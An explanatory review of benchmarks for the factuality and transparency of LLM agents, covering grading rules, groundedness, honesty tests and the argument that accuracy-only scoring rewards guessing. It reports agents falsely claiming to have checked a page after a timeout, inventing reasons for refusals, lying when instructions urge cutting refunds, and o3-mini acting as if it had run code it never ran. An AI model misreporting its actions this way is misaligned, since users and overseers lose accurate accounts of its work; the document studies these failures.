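# Evaluation benchmarks for factuality and transparency of LLM agents: what they measure and where they mislead

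## What these benchmarks are made of and what they claim to measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's order database, so that it can act over several steps instead of answering only from what it learned in training. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Factuality benchmarks test whether an agent's statements are true. Transparency benchmarks test whether the agent accurately reports its sources, actions and failures. Developers use the scores to compare systems and choose between designs, and organisations look to them for evidence that an agent is fit for the job.

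### The agent loop and the parts of a benchmark

An agent works in a loop. After a user makes a request, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. The software around the model runs the call and returns an observation, and the model then either makes another call or writes its report to the user. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) formalizes one pass through this loop. Given a query *q* and standing instructions *s*, the model makes a call *c*, the tool returns a payload *z*, and the model writes a response *y* from all four. The payload is valid, V(*z*) = 1, if it contains usable data for the query; otherwise V(*z*) = 0. The response *y* can be correct even when *z* is not valid, and an examiner who sees only *q* and *y* cannot tell whether *z* was valid.

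An agent's harness is the software around the model, made up of its prompts, tools, memory, step limits and retries. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent benchmarks do not separate the model's ability from the harness's design. For example, a rule that retries a failed page load twice can raise a score without any change to the model.

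The other parts have fairly settled names, most of which appear in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task has defined inputs and success criteria, and the agent attempts it inside an environment of websites, files or databases. Each attempt is a trial, and the full record of messages, tool calls and results is the trace. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide sketches a customer-refund task with three graders, and an agent can pass any one of them while failing the others. One checks the database for a processed refund, another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, and the third, itself a language model, judges whether the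 reply was based on the policy the agent had fetched.

A metric turns the graders' verdicts into a number, usually the share of tasks passed, and the average over all tasks becomes the headline score. Averages hide a good deal. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers who watch a composite score move by a few points and have no idea why. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about shop policies, and in ten of them the policy page fails to load. Two agents answer the other 90 correctly. On the ten failures one agent reports each time that it could not read the page, while the other guesses and is right five times. A grader that only matches answers gives the candid agent 90 and the guesser 95. (What an "I don't know" ought to earn is a question with a theory of its own.)

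### One failed lookup, several ways to go wrong

A customer asks an online shop's support agent how long they have to return a pair of headphones. The current policy is 30 days. The agent tries to open the policy page, and the live page does not load. What happens next can go several ways:

| What the tool returned | The agent's reply | Is the policy claim true? | Did the agent's evidence support it? | Is the account of the lookup accurate? |
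|---|---|---|---|---|
| A timeout error | "You have 30 days." | Yes | No | No account |
| A saved copy from last year | "The policy page gives you 60 days." | No | Yes | Yes, apart from the copy's age |
| A timeout error | "I checked the policy page. You have 30 days." | Yes | No | No |
| A timeout error | "The policy page did not load, so I can't confirm the return window." | No claim | – | Yes |

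Factuality, the third column, depends only on the shop's actual policy, while groundedness, the fourth, depends on the evidence the agent had or cited. The standard test for groundedness comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows some inference. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, though it never mentions his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether the source is right. By their test, the 60-day answer passes, and the bare "You have 30 days" fails because a timeout error doesn't support any claim about returns.

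*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formalises the gap between faithfulness and factual correctness. It treats an answer as a set of claims *c* and compares them with a reference text *R*. Under the faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if *R* fails to support any one claim (*R* ⊭ *c*). Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination only if *R* contradicts a claim (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*) or a specific claim is untrue. Both criteria accept a correct answer with nothing added, and both reject a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added. They disagree when the added detail is true but missing from the reference. If *R* is whatever the tool returned, a correct answer of "You have 30 days" after a timeout is a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the other. In the study itself,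 *R* is a benchmark's short answer key, so strict faithfulness penalises an agent for adding true details that the key omits.

Other benchmarks define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (2025) defines it as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so an answer faithful to outdated training data is a factual error but not a hallucination. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

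The reply "I checked the policy page. You have 30 days" makes one claim about the shop's policy and another about what the agent did. An answer key covers only the first. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the second, on the principle that a browser timeout "does not justify 'I verified the page'". The model sees the request and the failed tool's output. Evaluators also have a list, hidden from the model, of the evidence a legitimate answer would have needed, and they mark any claim that depends on missing evidence. If the browser timed out, "I checked the policy page" is a false success. "30 days" counts as a fabricated detail, even though it is correct, because claims are scored on whether the agent had evidence for them.

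An agent can also fail at transparency while appearing cautious. Sethi and colleagues sort replies to an unusable payload into four groups: an honest report of the failure, a hedged answer ("probably 30 days, though I couldn't load the page"), a fabrication, and an unfaithful refusal, in which the agent withholds the answer but invents the reason ("I'm not permitted to discuss refund terms"). Their benchmark counts outdated data as a failed payload, so an agent that presents a visibly expired policy as current commits a fabrication, even though the same sentence passes the "According to *P*" test. If nothing on the saved copy shows its age, the fault seems to lie with the tool rather than the agent.

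Citations raise the same problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes how a model can write an answer from what it learned in training, then scan the retrieved passages and cite whichever one fits. The passage supports the sentence, so the citation is correct, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use the passage to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful when the answer causally depends on the cited document. A reader who follows the link and finds "30 days" there can confirm that the citation is correct, but can't tell whether it is faithful.

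Measuring honesty requires another comparison, between what a model states and what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call a model inaccurate when its belief is false, and say it lies when it states something that contradicts its belief and intends the hearer to believe the statement. They identify the belief by asking the question neutrally three times, with further indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They then ask again under a prompt that gives the model a reason to deceive. A shop agent that answers "30 days" when asked neutrally, but "14 days" when its instructions urge it to cut refunds, lies by this definition. An agent that sincerely repeats the outdated 60 days is honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest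 (−0.60), so accuracy would have been a poor proxy for honesty.

Whether language models have beliefs is contested. Ren and colleagues avoid this question by treating the answers a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure as its beliefs. Many agent tests don't elicit beliefs even in this sense. Sethi and colleagues report a "dishonest rate" that adds fabrications to unfaithful refusals, but this rate measures transparency, because they compare the reply with the payload and never elicit what the model took to be true.

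### Two things called transparency

So far transparency has meant the agent's own account of its work, but the word also covers developer disclosure, which is what a company publishes about the agent and its tests. To measure the agent's account, a grader compares each reply with the trace. To measure disclosure, reviewers read the company's documents and record whether it states which harness it used, how many trials it ran and who graded them. Neither kind of transparency guarantees the other. For example, a company can publish exhaustive documents about an agent that misreports its lookups.

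There is less evidence on disclosure for agents than for models in general. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed recommended evaluation practices in 52 studies and found agreement that communication and reporting are weak, but it excluded agent testing as too new.

Both kinds depend on who is reading. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi et al., 2026) treats transparency as dependent on the audience as well as the information, because raw probabilities that inform an engineer are opaque to a compliance officer with a legal duty to oversee the system. In one test in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul et al., 2026), an agent accumulated more than 400,000 tokens (words or word fragments) on a single question about motor racing. A trace of that length is complete, but hardly anyone could check a reply against it by hand.

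### Common design choices

Benchmarks that share a name can differ in how they pose questions. A program can grade fixed answers, such as "30 days", by matching text. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found exact matching in 81.3% of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*. A two-page comparison of refund policies has no single right wording, so the grader must break it into separate claims or apply a rubric.

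Without tools, a test measures what the model remembers, but when the model can use tools, the result also depends on the search engine, the harness and what the web contained that day. A live policy page may change after the answer key is written, which is why *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises freezing the environment at release. Yehudai and colleagues distinguish static environments, where the agent predicts actions against recorded pages and its mistakes have no consequences, from dynamic ones, where each action changes what the agent sees next. A sandboxed copy of an online shop can be frozen and still dynamic, though it cannot reproduce the range of odd failures on the live site.

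Benchmarks can grade an agent's final answer or its whole trace. Gritta and colleagues wrote a checklist of required steps for the racing question, which asked for the total points scored by drivers over 28 in a particular race. GPT-4.1 got the right total with a compliance score of 84 out of 100, but did the sum without the required code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for compliance and got the answer wrong. A third model, o3-mini, failed the question and responded as if it had run the code when it had not. The study has only 20 questions, but it shows that a final answer reveals little about the steps behind it. Grading those steps requires the full trace, which an outside tester may not have.

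Graders may be programs, people or language models. Programs are fast and repeatable but reject valid answers written in an unexpected form. Human experts are the reference standard and cost the most. An LLM judge can grade open-ended text at scale, provided someone has checked its accuracy against human graders.

### From a score to a decision about use

Anyone who approves an agent because of its score assumes that the score shows the agent did the tasks, that doing the tasks shows it has an ability, and that the ability shows how it will behave in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues more generally that a score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions that connect the two. Four kinds of validity describe where that connection can fail.

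Zhu, Jin and colleagues call an agent evaluation rigorous only when it has both outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict shows the task was really done. A judge that accepts "I checked the policy page" without looking at the trace fails this test. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. If the answer to a question is 30 days and a model would guess that anyway, the question lacks task validity, because an agent that cannot read a page will still pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, gave credit for returning nothing when the customer's request was impossible to grant.

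A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. A benchmark with sound tasks and graders can still lack it, for instance if its "transparency" questions only check that a reply includes a link. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, and 47.8% of the definitions given for the measured properties were contested. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Correlations between benchmarks that shared a safety concept were often weak, and the accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Weak correlation does not prove a test invalid, because a concept such as bias may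 have several legitimate parts, but a shared "safety" label is not enough to justify substituting one score for another. All 56 benchmarks were single-turn, and agents add a harness and an environment, which can make rankings diverge further.

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour in actual use. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a benchmark must capture enough of the structure of the deployment setting to predict performance there. An agent that reports every failed page load in a test may later face conditions the test left out, such as customers who press it for a straight answer or a site that serves an old copy without an error message. To test predictive validity, researchers have to compare scores with outcomes outside the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) attempts this for commonsense reasoning and adds a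 harder requirement, that the score should give a buyer information that the model's general capability does not. For the shop, that would mean evidence that agents with better transparency scores misstate its refund policy to fewer customers than their general capability alone would predict. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers rarely validate benchmarks against deployment outcomes.

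## Theory: what different scoring rules reward

In the shop-policy example, a grader that only matched answers put the guesser ahead of the candid agent, 95 to 90. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that most influential benchmarks grade this way, and that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, by which they mean stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint.

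### Why a guess never scores worse than "I don't know"

A binary grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. If a model's best candidate answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0. When the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is right, the best candidate always has some chance, so abstaining is never the best choice. This holds for any kind of model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point and "I don't know" has none.

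The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

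### From a penalty to a threshold

The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This exceeds 0 exactly when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

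| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. Answering now earns *p* and abstaining earns *t*, so answering pays when *p* > *t*, as before. Subtracting *t* from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − *t* turns them into 1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong, and this last figure equals −*L*. The two schemes therefore always favour the same choice. At *t* = 0.75 the 60%-sure model compares 0.6 for answering with 0.75 for abstaining, and abstains. (The preprint misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2. Under that penalty a model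 that is 70% sure should answer, and under the correct penalty of 3 it should not.)

The shop agent that guessed was right on five of its ten guesses. With a penalty of 1 it ties with the candid agent at 90 points, and with a penalty of 3 it falls to 80.

Penalising errors is an old idea. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970, and exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers. Some recent tests of language models do it too, including AA-Omniscience, whose net score subtracts errors from correct answers. Usually, though, the grader applies the penalty afterwards and the question does not mention it. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which the question states how the grader will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. If the penalty is hidden, models cannot adjust to it,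 so a harsh penalty favours those that abstain often and a mild one favours those that rarely do. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It requires the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, without having to report a probability.

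The researchers want open rubrics added to mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They argue that a separate hallucination test has little influence when many headline scores still reward guessing.

### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

Scoring can explain why models keep guessing, but not where the false answers come from. Kalai and colleagues explain their origin through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. They prove that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

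Take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Now build an "is it valid?" test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

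generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability the model puts on texts above the cut-off and their actual share of the training data. The factor of 2 arises because an erroneous text above the cut-off makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, while the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|*E*|. Valid texts below the cut-off also raise the error rate. A calibrated model puts about as much probability below the cut-off as the training data does, but the valid texts there can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of it, so the rest falls on errors.

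A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that let it tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. Birthdays have no such pattern, so if someone's birthday never appeared in training, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

A further theorem ties the error rate to facts that appear only once in training. Its source is an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If many birthdays appear once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the proof relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers it never saw. One may therefore imagine nature choosing those answers after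 training ends, when no classifier can beat a coin toss on them. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *sr* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, and |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The researchers summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter for small samples. With a million examples and δ = 0 the guaranteed rate is only about 8%, and with 100 million it is about 18%.

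Both theorems assume error-free training data, a finite set of plausible texts, and questions drawn from the same distribution in training and use. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic and expect real error rates to be higher. The bounds are also weak unless the model is well calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues argue the usual pretraining objective encourages. The singleton theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all others, with a single way to write it. Birthdays fit this description well, but references to books and articles don't, because most publications appear many times in training text. Models have still invented references, and the researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of publications.

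Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and later training can also make a language model less calibrated in this sense.

### Ten benchmarks and four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues checked how common binary grading is in ten benchmarks featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included SWE-bench, the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to score replies to real user requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such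 as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so an abstention could still score below a fabrication.

The sample is only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence, so it supports a claim about the scores that developers advertise, not about benchmarks in general. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, also contains tests where "can't tell" is often the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error does not measure hallucination either, because a model that answers every question wrongly still gets a perfect calibration score if it gives each answer 0% confidence.

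Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a developer who watches the score would adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. The technique was a consistency check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. In February 2026, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tested penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In the table, each arrow runs from the mean score without the check to the mean score with it.

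| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty 1, no rule stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

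The check reduced both errors and ordinary accuracy in every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved the score at all four penalties.

The table also shows that with a penalty of 1, the check improves the score even when the model isn't told about the penalty, so deducting points is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule mainly helps the model without the check, as when Grok 4 rises from 0.02 to 0.22. The result at a stated penalty of 0 needs care because the researchers used a different check there. The instructions forbade abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers, which unsurprisingly did not lower accuracy.

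At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below the 0 that a program would get by always abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the scores, which range from −0.05 to −0.31 at a penalty of 3 and from −1.01 to −1.50 at a penalty of 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

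### Do models obey a stated threshold?

A model that abstains more under an open rubric may be comparing its chance of being right with the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the word "abstain". Moon, an independent researcher, tested these two explanations. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three training stages of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, added or removed one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

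At *t* = 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although following the rule should raise it. Rewording the rule affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. With *t* fixed at 0.75, one paraphrase produced 35% abstention and another 10%.

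Moon also checked whether models made consistent decisions on individual questions. A model whose belief about an answer stays the same should not decline at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer at 0.9. On average, checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its candidate answer was correct, so that it only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some gave their own estimate about as much weight as the supplied probability, so this test does not fully isolate the ability to compare the two numbers.

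With the extra line, one open model's abstention rate was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But in four other open models, the rate stayed between 38% and 66% and rose by at most 3.4 points.

The small models behaved differently from the frontier models, but the difference is hard to interpret. Moon gave the four finished small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. Size may be the reason, though the questions and graders also differed, and two models with 32 billion parameters barely responded to the threshold either. A rising abstention rate also does not prove that the frontier models follow the rule. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although its instructions set the threshold at 10%. A benchmark with an open rubric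 therefore needs to report how often the model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and on which questions they change.

Moon also tried enforcing the threshold with software outside the model. The software prompted the model for the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted that probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded *t*. At *t* = 0.5, this method clearly did better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method sometimes did worse than always abstaining.

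### Who sets the penalty?

The derivation gives the threshold for a given penalty, but not the penalty itself. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. The size of the penalty can change how models rank. On the SimpleQA figures for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, for example, any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead, and any above about 0.77 puts both behind a program that never answers.

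Kalai and colleagues agree that the right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They argue in their preprint that a stated threshold makes grading objective even if it is arbitrary or random. That is a good defence of open rubrics as a fair contest, but a buyer still has to find the score at the penalty that matches its own costs. Suppose a correct answer about returns saves the shop $2 of staff time, a wrong one costs it $6 in refunds and complaints, and an abstention passes the customer to a person as usual. The shop's penalty is then 3, and a leaderboard that uses a penalty of 1 would favour agents that answer too readily.

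Customers also rarely state a confidence threshold. The researchers acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, where a model has to judge how much an error would matter. An agent that perfectly follows an instruction to abstain below 75% confidence can still misjudge which questions call for caution.

### Does better scoring change training?

The claim that benchmarks encourage hallucination assumes that developers build models to score well on them. Kalai and colleagues say developers do this through their choice of data, architectures and algorithms, but their experiment changed only prompts and grading, so it did not test this. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy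 as a result.

The best evidence that scoring rules can shape behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, where the score is the training signal. One common method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that if a wrong answer and an abstention both earn −1, training does not favour admitting ignorance over answering wrongly. Scoring abstentions 0 makes them preferable to wrong answers. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

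A binary reward can teach models to abstain when uncertain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) did this with a reward that penalised any response containing false content. The result fits the theory, which applies only to graders that treat abstention as failure.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole approach. It argues that a language model only computes the next word and never chooses whether to answer, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't stop it from hallucinating. The training results count against the strong version of this view. "I don't know" is also a string of words, and rewards make a model more or less likely to produce it. Moon's results give some support to a weaker version, since a model can say "I don't know" frequently without comparing its chance of being right with any threshold.

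Training a model to make that comparison is harder. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an untrained threshold, although it should answer more questions when the threshold is lower. Training on four thresholds produced the right order, but adding one line that asked for a brief reply brought the model back to answering 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

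### Agents that can look things up

Search does not remove the incentive to guess. According to the preprint, the argument about binary grading applies to any model, including one with retrieval when the search fails to settle the question. The theory treats *p*, the chance of being right, as fixed at the moment of decision, but an agent can change it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that for search agents, whether a question is answerable changes as evidence accumulates.

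Suppose the shop agent is 60% sure of the return window after the page fails to load, and a second attempt has a 50% chance of loading the page and confirming the answer. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering now scores −0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0. Trying again, and abstaining if the page still fails, scores 0.5 on average before any deduction for the attempt. The threshold formula compares only answering and abstaining. It can't be used to decide when an agent should stop searching because it leaves out the time, money or risk that another search involves.

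This also complicates any test of obedience. Moon's consistency check assumes that beliefs stay the same when the threshold changes. But a diligent agent might decline a question after one search at a threshold of 0.5, then answer it after five searches at 0.9. That would look like a violation in the abstention data, and only the trace would show the extra searches.

The score under these rules also doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work. An agent that falsely reports a successful lookup still earns the full point if its answer is right, whatever the penalty. A higher penalty makes the agent more careful about the number of days but gives it no reason to be truthful about the lookup.

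## Question sets with fixed answers

The simplest way to test factuality is to ask a model questions with stored answers and have a grader compare its replies with those answers. SimpleQA, the source of the 4,326 questions in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, is the best-known test of this kind.

### SimpleQA and the effect of search

Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Human trainers wrote questions with one short answer that was unlikely to change over time, and looked for questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. An LLM judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

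In 2025, Google researchers removed near-duplicates and questions with unreliable answers from SimpleQA, and called the remaining 1,000 questions SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that accuracy on this version rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those models are now a generation or more old, and testers have moved on to harder questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, lists neither version of SimpleQA among its evaluations. The best model in late 2026 answers 79% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, the company's own recall test.

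All these scores come from models answering from memory. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered 49% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly without search. With a search tool, GPT-5-thinking reached about 95%. The higher score shows that the model can find a page and copy the right fact from it, not that it has more facts in memory. A search may also find a copy of the benchmark with its answers.

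Mistakes in the answer key start to matter when scores get close to 95%. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's stored answers are wrong, so an agent that was always right would score about 97%. Errors in the key could therefore account for more than half of GPT-5-thinking's missing five points. An agent could score above 97% only by repeating some of the key's mistakes, which might happen if it found the same faulty page that the question writer had used. SimpleQA is no longer much use for separating good agents from very good ones when they can search.

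### The FACTS suite and its average

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests that Google released in December 2025. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, runs the tests and keeps part of each question set private.

FACTS Parametric tests a model's memory with 2,104 questions. The researchers started from questions that many users had shown interest in, kept those with an answer in Wikipedia, and dropped any that one of five open models could answer. Three people then checked each question. One example is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

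FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, many of which need several lookups. One asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years, which is 5821. The researchers removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in score can't come from one model having a better engine.

FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked some as essential. To pass, a reply must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. One model described a mural of the alphabet and covered all four essential facts, but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature.

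FACTS Grounding uses two LLM judges instead of stored answers. The model writes a long reply based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the judges check whether the document supports every claim. They also reject replies that are too vague to help. The benchmark tests whether replies are grounded in the document, not whether they are factually correct.

The headline FACTS score is the plain average of the four accuracy figures. These are some of the launch scores:

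| Model | Average | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have average scores within a tenth of a point of each other, but Gemini 2.5 Flash leads by 24 points on Grounding and GPT-4.1 leads by 21 on Parametric. A shop whose agent answers from a policy document should compare models on Grounding and can mostly ignore Parametric. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score but did worse on Grounding than the model it replaced.

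Like other accuracy scores, the average also does not show how often a model declines to answer. On the Search questions, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 65.0% correctly and declined 26.9%, which leaves about 8% wrong. OpenAI's o3 answered 74.8% correctly and declined 7.3%, which leaves about 18% wrong, so it scores almost ten points higher despite making more than twice as many errors.

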